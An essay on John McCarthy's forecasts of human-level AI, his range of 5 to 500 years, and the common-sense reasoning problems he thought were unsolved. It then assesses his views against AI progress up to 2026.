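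His doubt about household robots gives a rough lower limit for his forecast. In the September 1987 draft, he expected human-level AI to give everyone robot servants. If it had come in the 1990s, the servants would probably have arrived before 2037. So when he doubted that they would arrive within 50 years, he probably also doubted that human-level AI would arrive much before 2037. The doubling interpretation has its median in the same year. The inference is loose, since he may have considered robot hands a separate difficulty, and the two remarks are 20 years apart. Together, though, they suggest that he thought human-level AI more likely to come after the 2030s than before, and more likely to come by 2100 than not.

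Laplace's rule of succession gives nearly the same result for 2004, 49 years after the Dartmouth proposal. It puts the chance of human-level AI at 9% within 5 years, 50% within 50 years and 91% within 500 years. The median is again 50 years, and McCarthy's limits leave out 9% at each end, though he is unlikely to have worked this out.

### A range that moves with the speaker

McCarthy counted the 5 to 500 years from the time he was speaking. When he spoke in 1987, the earliest year was 1992, and when he spoke in 2004, it was 2009. Because the range always began five years in the future, nobody could say that he had missed a date.

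An honest revision of a forecast takes account of the years that have passed. Suppose that someone in 1987 had expected human-level AI in 5 to 500 years, with every doubling of the wait equally likely. The median date would have been 2037. By 2004, with no human-level AI, waits shorter than 17 years would have been ruled out. The median of the remaining range would have been the square root of 17 × 500, or about 92 years after 1987, which is 2079. The chance of success by 2026 would have fallen from 45% to 25%.

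Restarting the same range in 2004 gives a median of 2054 and a chance of 32%. On this interpretation, McCarthy became slightly more hopeful by repeating his old answer than the passing of 17 years alone would justify. He may have had grounds for this, since the 2007 abstract mentions "important progress" as well as slowness, but more likely he had a stock answer and saw no reason to recalculate it. If every year is equally likely, restarting the range makes little difference, moving the median from 2245, which accounts for the 17 years, to 2256.

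### Whether the range says anything

A critic could fairly object that McCarthy's forecast ran almost no risk of being proved wrong. Only three outcomes could have refuted the 1987 version: human-level AI before 1992, after 2487, or never. The first did not happen, and nobody alive in 1987 will be able to check the other two. His colleagues made forecasts that people could test. Nilsson, who later wrote a memoir of McCarthy, reported in 1984 that many AI scientists expected machines to equal and surpass human mental abilities, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty", which means by 2034. If the wait is as likely to fall between 5 and 10 years as between 10 and 20, and so on for each doubling, McCarthy's range gives an even chance that it will exceed the fifty years those scientists thought would surely be enough.

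Forecasters who want to avoid being wrong can also end up saying very little. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Aaronson describes being tempted, after failing to foresee the rise of generative AI, to make only a few safe predictions about the future, such as that the laws of mathematics and physics would probably continue to hold.

McCarthy's range can be defended as informative because it contradicted two groups of people who were certain. At the 1984 convention, one company's brochure for a decision-making program read, "We've built a better brain." McCarthy's "at least five years" was a useful warning to that company's customers, and it proved correct. The other group consisted of philosophers who held that AI was impossible in principle. McCarthy maintained that intelligence was a scientific problem like others that people had solved.

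The record of more precise forecasts also supports McCarthy's wide range. Armstrong (2014) examined five famous predictions about AI, including the Dartmouth proposal, and found that experts were generally overconfident and that predictions of every type needed more uncertainty. McCarthy himself had been overconfident at Dartmouth and in the chess bet, but by 1987 he had corrected this more thoroughly than most of his colleagues.

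But he could have been just as uncertain and still said which parts of the range he thought more likely. Michie's 1972 survey, which Grace describes, had done this for a group of researchers. A student who heard McCarthy's answer in 1987 and wondered whether human-level AI would come within a working life of about 40 years could have taken the chance to be 7% or nearly even. Those chances would justify different decisions, and the range is consistent with both. McCarthy evidently had an opinion, because in 2007 he favoured one century out of the five, though he did so in a single sentence and didn't say how much he would bet.

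## The ideas McCarthy thought were missing, 1996 to 2011

McCarthy gave his range of 5 to 500 years partly because he thought nobody had yet formulated some of the main problems. From the mid-1990s he tried to formulate them himself. His main list is in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a paper he wrote in 1996, then revised and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007.

### The common sense informatic situation

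An informatic situation is, roughly, the information available to a person or machine when deciding what to do. In what McCarthy called a bounded informatic situation, someone has decided in advance what needs to be taken into account. In chess, for example, the rules and the state of the game contain everything a program needs to choose a legal move and work out its consequences, so it never has to consider whether anything else is relevant.

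Scientific theories are bounded too. Astronomers who calculate a comet's path from Newton's law of gravity usually leave out the gas that escapes from the comet and the electromagnetic forces of the solar wind. If those turn out to matter, a person has to make a new theory.

People usually act in what McCarthy called the "common sense informatic situation", in which the known facts are incomplete, nothing limits in advance which facts may be relevant, and nobody can fully determine what an action will lead to. He thought the key to human-level AI was making a machine that operates successfully in this situation.

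A situation can be uncertain and still be bounded. A poker player doesn't know the opponents' cards but does know that they come from a deck of 52, so a program can assign a probability to every possible hand. In the common sense situation, nobody has a complete list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

McCarthy's favourite illustration came from an article in a physics journal about how to grade an exam question. The question asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner expects the student to measure the air pressure at the bottom and the top, and to multiply the difference by the ratio of the density of mercury to that of air. Mercury is about 11,000 times as dense as air, so if the mercury stands 9 millimetres lower on the roof, the building is about 100 metres high. But a student might also propose to:

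- drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall
- compare the building's shadow with the barometer's
- lower the barometer to the ground on a string and measure the string
- abseil down the building, using the barometer as a measuring rod
- offer the barometer to the janitor in exchange for the height
- ignore the barometer, count the storeys and multiply by ten feet

McCarthy was interested in what the grader has to know. Some of it is physics, such as Galileo's law that an object falls a distance of ½*gt*² in time *t*. But to use the law, the grader also has to know that buildings have roofs and that an object dropped from the edge of one will usually reach the ground. To judge the janitor answer, the grader has to know that people trade things and what janitors are likely to know. No matter how many relevant facts the examiners list, the next student may think of an answer that needs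 one they left out.

Most students infer from the setting, a physics exam, that they should use the barometer to measure pressure, which turns an unbounded problem into a bounded one. McCarthy wrote that in almost all AI programs, a person had set those bounds before the program started. He thought a human-level machine would have to do this for itself, and that formalizing relevance in a useful way "promises to be difficult".

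In 1958 Bar-Hillel doubted that McCarthy's advice taker could pick out the few relevant facts. By 1996 McCarthy saw that problem as central to what was missing for human-level AI.

### Elaboration tolerance

After narrowing a problem, a reasoner may learn something that widens it again. McCarthy called the ability to take in new facts or changed circumstances without starting over "elaboration tolerance." McCarthy (1988) called his draft *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts* a first attempt to treat the idea systematically. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, tested it on an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat them.

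The computer scientist Saul Amarel had reduced the puzzle to three digits, for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the task is to get from 331 to 000. Only 32 combinations exist, and a student can easily write a program that searches them and finds a solution in 11 crossings.

McCarthy then added a sentence or two at a time to the puzzle. In one variant there is an oar on each bank, and one person can row with a single oar but two people need both. A human reader can soon see that a cannibal should row across alone and bring back the second oar, and then the original solution works. A missionary can't go, because that would leave two missionaries with three cannibals. Amarel's three digits can't represent the oars, so a programmer would have to redesign the representation.

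In another variant, one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. Under McCarthy's logical formula, a group could cross only if it had one or two members. A person would only need to hear the extra sentence to understand that Jesus could walk beside the boat, but McCarthy had to change the formula to leave Jesus out of the count. He could do this only because he knew exactly how he had written it, and he called it "education by brain surgery".

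McCarthy collected about 20 of these variants and admitted that he did not know how to write a set of logical sentences that could accommodate most of them. The advice taker of 1958 was supposed to accept new facts in this way, but 45 years later he could not get the same flexibility for a puzzle about a rowing boat.

### Nonmonotonic reasoning

People who hear the puzzle also assume many things it does not mention, such as that there is no bridge, that the boat does not leak and that nobody needs a visa to cross the river. Ordinary mathematical logic does not allow such assumptions because it is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. A program that had proved from the original puzzle that any two people can row across could not withdraw this conclusion when it learned about the oars, and would end up with a contradiction.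 Nonmonotonic reasoning lets a program draw the conclusion and withdraw it later.

*Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) gives a legal example. If a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even without having said that the bird could fly. But if the bird is a penguin and the customer complains that the builder wasted money on a top, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have said the bird was a penguin.

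In a note of October 2006, McCarthy explained why this requires extending logic. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1929 that, in standard first-order logic, any sentence true in every case the premises allow can be proved from them. To reach further conclusions, a system must therefore infer sentences that are false in some of those cases. Nonmonotonic systems do this by considering only preferred cases, such as those in which the boat works.

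### Birds and penguins

McCarthy's own method of nonmonotonic reasoning was circumscription, which he introduced in 1980. *Circumscription* (McCarthy 1996), an online edition of the 1980 paper, describes the method's conclusions as conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. In many applications, the program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow.

He applied it to birds after Minsky challenged supporters of logic to express the facts about which birds can fly. McCarthy's 2004 slides still included a version with penguins, which has five rules. A thing can be abnormal in some aspects and normal in others, so ab1(x) means that x is abnormal in aspect 1, and likewise for ab2 and ab3. The arrow means "implies".

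1. not ab1(x) → not flies(x). Things normally don't fly.
2. bird(x) → ab1(x). Birds are exceptions to rule 1.
3. bird(x) and not ab2(x) → flies(x). Birds normally fly.
4. penguin(x) → ab2(x). Penguins are exceptions to rule 3.
5. penguin(x) and not ab3(x) → not flies(x). Penguins normally don't fly.

In ordinary logic these rules do not settle whether a canary flies, because it might be abnormal in aspect 2 for some unknown reason. Circumscription adds one more condition. If some other choice of abnormal things and flying things also satisfied the five rules, its abnormalities could not be a smaller part of the ones chosen. The program takes it as given which things are birds and which are penguins, and works out the rest:

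1. Rule 2 makes every bird abnormal in aspect 1, and rule 4 makes every penguin abnormal in aspect 2. No choice can avoid these abnormalities.
2. Nothing else has to be abnormal, because all five rules hold if the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins. The abnormalities in step 1 are therefore the fewest possible.
3. Anything that is not a bird is normal in aspect 1, so by rule 1 it does not fly.
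4. A bird that is not a penguin is normal in aspect 2, so by rule 3 it flies.
5. A penguin is normal in aspect 3, so by rule 5 it does not fly.

As a result, flies(x) is true exactly when bird(x) is true and penguin(x) is false. To record later that a penguin called Pete flies, the program only has to add the sentence flies(Pete). Rule 5 then makes Pete abnormal in aspect 3, and the program drops its old conclusion that Pete doesn't fly. The rules themselves stay the same.

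The example works, but a person has made some of the important decisions. McCarthy pointed out that the program must not also be free to choose which things are birds. If it could choose which things are birds and which are penguins, it could remove every abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. He had no satisfactory general way for a program to work out which terms to hold fixed.

Small changes to the rules also caused trouble. In the 1984 paper, McCarthy considered a program that is given a separate rule that canaries normally fly and the fact that Tweety is a canary, but not the fact that canaries are birds. Tweety must then be an exception either to the rule that things don't fly or to the rule that canaries do. Circumscription doesn't favor either exception, so it leaves open whether Tweety flies. McCarthy could get the right answer by giving some abnormalities priority over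 others, but he had no general method for setting the priorities.

McCarthy had hoped that one simple scheme of abnormalities would be enough to express common sense knowledge. The Tweety problem came up as he neared a paper's deadline, and he wrote that he was hopeful of solving it. In *From Here to Human-Level AI* he reported that the simple scheme "didn't work out when I tried it", though he still expected some common mechanism to work. In 2004 he conjectured that simple abnormality theories were not enough.

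### What he counted as solved

McCarthy did think logical AI had made progress. His best-developed tool was situation calculus, a notation in which each action or event turns one situation into another. In the 2004 slides, he described three old problems about actions as "significantly solved" in situation calculus. The table gives his judgements on these and some other problems, with the year of each.

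| Problem | Example | McCarthy's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Frame problem: avoiding a long list of what an action leaves unchanged | Painting a block does not move it | Significantly solved (2004) |
| Qualification problem: avoiding a list of everything an action requires | Air passengers must wear clothes, but travel agents don't mention it | Significantly solved (2004) |
| Ramification problem: handling side effects | Moving a table also moves the cup on it | Significantly solved (2004) |
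| Events that happen at the same time | Two people act in New York and in Europe | Partly done (2004) |
| Dividing a situation into regions that interact | Separate fights on a Go board | Hardly started (2004) |
| Elaboration tolerance | The oars and the walking missionary | Goal not achieved (2003) |
| Sufficiently general nonmonotonic reasoning | Any subject, not just birds | Still undiscovered (2006) |

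The first three successes are narrow. McCarthy noted in the 1996 paper that most of the work on them concerned a single actor carrying out a sequence of actions specified in advance. Human-level intelligence would also need to deal with several actors and with continuous processes.

Go programs were then far weaker than chess programs, and McCarthy blamed this on the lack of a way to analyse parts of the board separately and then consider how they interact. Go programs turned out not to need a separate logical theory for this. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by combining a search through possible moves with neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

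Another problem was how to reason with concepts that nobody can define exactly. For many rocks near Mount Everest, there is no fact about whether they are part of the mountain. Yet Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay definitely climbed it in 1953, and McCarthy definitely never set foot on it. McCarthy thought a machine would have to draw firm conclusions from such concepts, and that trying to define them precisely was a waste of time.

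McCarthy thought the largest gap between people and computers was in heuristics, the knowledge of how to search for a solution. The gap was less obvious because computers were millions of times faster. His advice taker paper had proposed expressing such knowledge in sentences, but he now wrote that neither he nor anyone else had "been able to get a start on the problem" in almost 40 years. In the October 2006 note, he still had no specific proposals for programs that would reason about their own methods to choose efficient ones.

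McCarthy had worked mainly on what a machine has to know, as he had urged others to do in the 1973 memorandum. If the largest gap was in searching, much of the work toward human-level AI would have remained even if he had completely solved his common-sense reasoning examples about birds and oars.

### Whether other methods could avoid the problems

McCarthy accepted that methods other than logic might produce human-level AI. In 1996 he wrote that people evidently don't use logic as their basic way of representing things, so something else might work better, though nobody had found it. He expected researchers using any other method to run into the same problems. A neural network, for example, would also have to cope with new facts and loose concepts.

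In the 2004 slides, McCarthy wrote that if logical AI reached human level, people would understand how to represent the information needed to achieve goals. He conceded, however, that a learning or evolutionary system "might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding". This weakens his 1974 argument that conceptual breakthroughs had to come first, because a system that could learn what its builders did not understand could reach human level before anyone solved the problems on his list. It would still need a good enough learning method, and McCarthy doubted that bigger neural networks of the existing kind would provide one.

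The same issue came up at Dartmouth in July 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project. The mathematician David Mumford argued that probabilistic methods had gradually displaced brittle logic over those fifty years. Eugene Charniak said that statistics had taken over his field, language processing, because it worked. Peter Norvig of Google cited a program that translated between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, although none of the researchers behind it spoke Arabic.

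McCarthy had replied to the argument for probability in 1984. He did not object to using probabilities when the numbers were available, but he argued that this normally requires a fixed set of possibilities, and common sense has to deal with possibilities that nobody has listed. This is a good objection to a model whose designer writes down every possibility by hand. It is weaker against the translation program, which had found many regularities in text that its designers could not have listed. McCarthy could still reply that a machine can translate a sentence without having to act on it.

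### Why the early estimates failed

McCarthy explained the failed estimates in a 2006 talk, *Human-Level AI Is Harder Than It Seemed*. His main point was that people judge a task's difficulty by the obstacles they can see. He had said the same about the Heathkit robot in 1989, and the point applied equally to his hopes for the summer of 1956. An estimate based on the visible obstacles will be too short if others are hidden, however careful it is.

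His own career supports this explanation. In 1958 he knew that a program would have to store facts, find the right ones and reason from them. Logicians and AI researchers began to formalize nonmonotonic reasoning only in the late 1970s, and McCarthy did not name elaboration tolerance until 1988, though he later thought the idea was "distantly implicit" in the advice taker paper. Even a careful estimate of the work on his 1958 list would have left out both ideas. The list was still growing in 2004, when he asked what newborn babies have built in that researchers had not managed to build into programs.

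Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, one of the failed schemes McCarthy had named in his reply to Lighthill, had a hidden obstacle of this kind. As he described it in the 1996 paper, the program treated all problem solving as changing one expression into another by permitted steps. That works for a puzzle once somebody has written it down in the right form, so the difficulty of writing it down was hard to see.

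In the 2006 talk McCarthy also offered "excuses" for the slow progress, including that he and his colleagues had not been smart enough. He did not think money had been the main problem, and he complained that too much work had gone into short-term applications. In *Elaboration Tolerance* he had already criticized a fad for demanding that all research promise a practical benefit within three years. He wanted more test problems like the missionaries puzzle, which AI researchers could use as geneticists had used the fruit fly.

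The complaint about applications is the weakest of these. Researchers at SAIL had plenty of freedom from short-term demands in the 1960s but still didn't solve the main problems. Some of the later practical work also helped research. The translation program that Norvig described was useful and provided evidence about what a machine could learn from text.

The talk may be the origin of a shorter quotation. In slides on failed AI predictions, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes McCarthy as saying in 2006, "AI was harder than we thought." The talk's title refers to human-level AI rather than AI in general, and the difference matters because in October that year McCarthy wrote that AI had "advanced enormously" in fifty years without reaching human level.

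McCarthy's remark that a textbook written after 200 years would struggle to explain the delay is a similar explanation, but probably a much older one. He made it in an interview for the public television series *Thinking Allowed*. An episode guide places the interview in the first season, which suggests it dates from the 1980s. Danaylov (2013) posted the video as *John McCarthy (1927-2011) on Artificial Intelligence* after McCarthy's death, so the date of the post doesn't show when he gave the interview.

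The remark suggests that the missing ideas are simple, while his later papers list many hard problems. He may not have seen a conflict, since he doubted that a human-level program would need a separate part for each problem. He thought a logical program could probably manage with its two kinds of reasoning and a way to move between contexts. For example, "Holmes" means a judge in legal history but the judge's father, a poet, in literary history. Everything else the program needed would be particular knowledge stated in logic. On this view, a future student could find the design obvious even though nobody had seen it beforehand.

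### The next fifty years

McCarthy expected other people to find the missing ideas. In the abstract of a lecture from 2000, he wrote that people "just now starting their work in AI" were the most likely to formulate the problems precisely and solve them. If their careers last about 40 years, they would do so by around 2040. He ended the 2004 slides by asking for someone "young, smart, knowledgeable, and independent of the fashions in AI".

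McCarthy continued to describe human-level AI as very hard to achieve. A month after Stanford's self-driving car Stanley won a race across the Mojave Desert in October 2005, he compared reaching human-level logical AI to "crossing the desert in an automated vehicle but much harder".

At the Dartmouth anniversary, the organisers asked the surviving participants of 1956 what AI would be like in another fifty years. According to a paraphrase of his answer, McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured. Oliver Selfridge did not expect computers to reach human level by then, while Solomonoff thought that really smart machines were not far off. Kurzweil was confident that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years.

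McCarthy gave no percentage, but "likely" normally means more than an even chance. His 5-to-500-year range gives a 50% chance within 50 years if human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each doubling of the wait (5 to 10 years, 10 to 20, and so on), but only 9% if it is equally likely to arrive in any year. The first assumption therefore fits "likely" better. His answer is also more optimistic than his inclination in 2007 to bet on the twenty-first century, since 2056 is only just past the middle of that century.

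Three months after the conference he wrote that there was "still not a well accepted plausible plan for reaching human-level AI". Someone can consistently expect a result within fifty years without knowing how people will achieve it, but in 1974 McCarthy had written that nobody could estimate the time. By 2006 he was willing to give at least a rough estimate, although the breakthroughs he had thought necessary in 1974 had still not come. No forecast of his is known from the four years between the 2007 article and his death in October 2011, at age 84.

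## McCarthy's forecasts judged from 2026

Muehlhauser traced McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years to a 1977 press article, though the earliest of McCarthy's own files known to contain it is the January 1987 interview text. In the article, McCarthy said that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and believed it would take "five to 500 years". Markoff dated the Einstein remark to 1978, and his version adds Maxwells and Faradays, so McCarthy probably made the joke more than once.

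McCarthy was giving reporters a range only three years after he wrote that nobody could estimate the date. In a 1978 article he put domestic robots five to 500 years away, and in 1981 Minsky quoted him as saying "four to 400 years". Counted from 1977, the five-to-500-year range runs from 1982 to 2477. If every doubling of the wait is equally likely, the midpoint is 50 years, which gives 2027.

### McCarthy in later studies of forecasting

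Muehlhauser concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, that later writers often exaggerate the best-known predictions, and that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. McCarthy's drafts from the 1970s fit this last point. For the earlier period, Muehlhauser guessed that McCarthy's expectations were similar to Simon's and Minsky's. He relied on secondhand evidence, namely Moravec's sentence about the ten-year goal and Nilsson's account of the 2006 Dartmouth conference, where McCarthy said the 1956 workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

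Muehlhauser also quotes McCarthy directly, from a 1961 panel discussion. After John Pierce of Bell Labs described the limitations of AI programs, McCarthy called Pierce's general picture "almost completely false" because Pierce assumed that computers would stay as they were. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". McCarthy was clearly an optimist, but he gave no date, whereas Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The guess is plausible, but the evidence for McCarthy's timetable is still secondhand.

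Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used only the text of the Dartmouth proposal, because people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. They thought the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, but turned out very wrong. Some of the proposers had built computers and were used to solving hard problems by starting with simple models. Computers could already do calculations that had required highly skilled people, so the proposers had no reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder.

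The proposers had expected only a significant advance on one or more of the tasks in their proposal. Armstrong and colleagues therefore judged the result too severely when they objected that all the tasks were much harder than the proposers had claimed, and that nobody had completed them by 2014.

Their study of dated forecasts uses 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third placed the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years away, and experts' dates varied about as much as non-experts'. McCarthy's range did not fit the 15-to-25-year pattern.

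Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blamed overconfidence on four fallacies, including the belief that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Her conclusions dealt more with McCarthy's method than with his dates. She listed his logical approach among many attempts to give machines common sense, and wrote that no one yet knew how to capture such knowledge. Her slides quoted the line "AI was harder than we thought", which closely matches the sentence Nilsson reported, so it probably also comes from an account of the conference rather than from McCarthy's own writing.

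### Go and learning science from the Internet

In a short 2005 manifesto, McCarthy wrote that people could play Go at master level and learn science from the Internet, while the best programs could do neither. He was describing the programs of the time and set no dates, so later programs' success does not refute him. But the examples are fair tests of progress because he chose them himself.

AlphaGo passed the first test within eleven years, when it beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became even stronger without studying any human games. Mitchell pointed out that AlphaGo had no human-like idea of what a game is or what winning means. McCarthy had made much the same complaint about chess programs and would have made it about AlphaGo too.

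Learning science from the Internet took longer. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the Internet. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that developers measure this stage by how well the model compresses text. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

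Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of what such models have learned. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI released its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The AI had found the solution in 88 hours.

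On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

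AI has also passed McCarthy's second test, at least in mathematics, because a program that can contribute to such a proof has learned a great deal of science from text. In the 2004 slides, McCarthy asked what people must build into a system before it can learn from books. The answer appears to be a general learning method and very little knowledge of the subject, though the system also needs far more text than any student could read.

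The proof is also an extreme case of high performance without understanding, which McCarthy allowed for in 2004. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

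McCarthy had argued in the early 1960s that computers should check mathematical proofs, and here logic did that. But he also expected logic to be the machine's main way of thinking. In the manifesto he called logical AI the best hope, while allowing that neural nets might work. In 2004 he wrote that imitating biology "should work eventually", but that the approach of studying the problems the world presents was "presently ahead". Neural networks overtook that approach within about a decade, so he was wrong about which method was more promising.

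### A Moore's law for AI

McCarthy's "No" to a Moore's law for AI has held up less well. To measure progress, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times how long tasks take skilled people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the speaker reported that this length was doubling about every seven months. At that rate it grows about elevenfold in two years, far more than the doubling McCarthy had rejected.

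The speaker extended the trend and predicted that in early 2027 a model would do a full day's intellectual work with a 50% chance of success. Progress was faster. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours.

Another research group, Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress, tested how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. The main cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

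McCarthy's answer can still be defended in two ways. First, METR's trend starts in 2019, so there may have been nothing like it when he gave his talk. Second, the idea of performance doubling has a problem. Transistors on a chip can be counted, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no comparable scale, on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement. A test score is related to ability but is not the same thing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement has also become harder.

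These are good reasons to doubt that any single curve describes intelligence. But McCarthy denied that a forecaster could use such a trend, and he was wrong about that, at least for the years since 2019. A straight line drawn in 2025 gave a useful forecast, although it underestimated progress. It still could not give a date for human-level AI, because nobody knows what length of task a human-level machine would have to complete.

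### Whether the fundamental new ideas arrived

In the 2004 slides, McCarthy asked whether "more of the same" would lead to human-level AI. His examples were computers 1,000 times faster, bigger neural nets, and more axioms for CYC, a large collection of everyday facts that people had written by hand in logic. He answered "No" and added, "Most likely we need fundamental new ideas."

McCarthy was right that another 1,000-fold increase in computer speed would not be enough for human-level AI. In June 2016 the world's fastest supercomputer was about 2,600 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest when he gave the talk, and nobody had human-level AI. He was also right about CYC, since none of the leading systems of 2026 was developed from it. The main dispute is over what he said about neural nets.

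One side can argue that the new ideas did arrive. After 2004 researchers learned to train networks with many layers. In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, a network design in which each word of a text can draw directly on the other words, and most language models now use it. Reasoning models followed, trained with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that progress in algorithms had been the main source of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and outsiders had generally assumed more.

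The history of the transformer also fits McCarthy's view that important ideas look easy afterwards. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers had already identified its main ingredient.

The other side can argue that scale mattered most. Neural nets were an old idea by 2004, and the standard way of training them had been well known since 1986. Researchers lacked computing power. The Earth Simulator would have needed about 88,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. McCarthy thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level AI, which is hard to believe now that the most successful method needs so much more. Mitchell quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thought networks were "a few orders of magnitude off" the size of the brain and was sure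 "the hardware people will fix that". She gave this as an example of a fallacy, but Hinton's view of hardware has held up better than McCarthy's.

Patel expects much from better algorithms, but he also says that deep learning has not required much new theory in the past decade and a half. If "fundamental" means a new theory of intelligence, the ideas McCarthy wanted have not appeared.

It is hard to say how much ideas and faster machines each contributed, because some ideas work only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a network design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher who tested such a design on a small computer would probably have dropped it. Faster machines therefore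 helped researchers find out which ideas were good, as well as run them.

McCarthy was more right than wrong on the question he asked, since developers did not reach the systems of 2026 just by enlarging the networks of 2004. But he expected the necessary discoveries to be about representing knowledge, and most of the successful ones were about learning from data. He was also wrong to want the discoveries before the engineering, because the two had to advance together, and the engineering has cost far more than his figure of three tenths of a Manhattan Project.

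His argument that nobody can schedule a breakthrough now looks weaker too. Armstrong and colleagues separated goals that people can reach by steady work, which are fairly easy to date, from goals that need an unexpected idea. As an example of the second kind, they asked how anyone could predict when mathematicians would settle the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came twelve years later, and nobody is known to have predicted the date, which supports McCarthy. But if a company can get new ideas by running a model for longer, their arrival depends partly on computing power, which forecasters can measure.

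### The view that ideas are still missing

Some people who expect rapid progress still think that current models lack something basic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that a system like GPT-6 cannot automate all white-collar work. One such weakness is that models need far more examples than a person does. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project predicts that this weakness will disappear fairly quickly once AI does most AI research.

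The philosopher Toby Ord sees a different gap, writing in an essay that Patel quotes that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. Ord's standard is too high for judging human-level AI, since very few people have founded a field of mathematics. It is a better test of whether AI could make the kind of conceptual breakthrough McCarthy had in mind.

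Mitchell's candidates in 2021 were the basic knowledge that infants have of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to form abstractions and analogies. Language models have since become much better at problems of this kind posed in words, though robots are much further behind. The models improved without anyone first writing the knowledge down, which McCarthy had expected to be necessary.

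### Human-level AI by McCarthy's own criteria

In the 2004 slides, McCarthy went beyond his general definition of human-level AI and listed specific requirements, which he said applied equally to logical programs and neural nets. The table gives a rough judgement of whether the best models of December 2026 meet each of the requirements it covers, which are most of those he listed.

| Requirement | McCarthy's example or explanation | Do the best models meet it? |
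|---|---|---|
| Learning facts by being told | Laptop displays are mounted on glass | Yes, in ordinary language |
| Elaboration tolerance | Taking in new information without a redesign | Mostly, if someone can put the information into words |
| Reasoning about ill-defined things | The welfare of a chicken | Yes, in text |
| Counterfactual reasoning | What if another car had come over the hill? | Yes, in text |
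| Knowledge of other agents | Their likes, goals and fears | Partly |
| Telling reality from appearance | Solid objects behind flat images | Partly |
| Self-awareness | Observing its own mental state | Uncertain |
| Combining reflexes with deliberate action | Finding keys in a pocket and taking them out | No |
| Independence | Revising its own concepts in the light of experience | No |

Handling the keys is harder than it looks, because a hand has to find them by touch and adjust its grip while the person is thinking about something else. In the debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That this is still a forecast suggests robots cannot yet do housework as well as people. In 1987 McCarthy doubted that household servant robots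 would arrive by 2037, and he could still be right.

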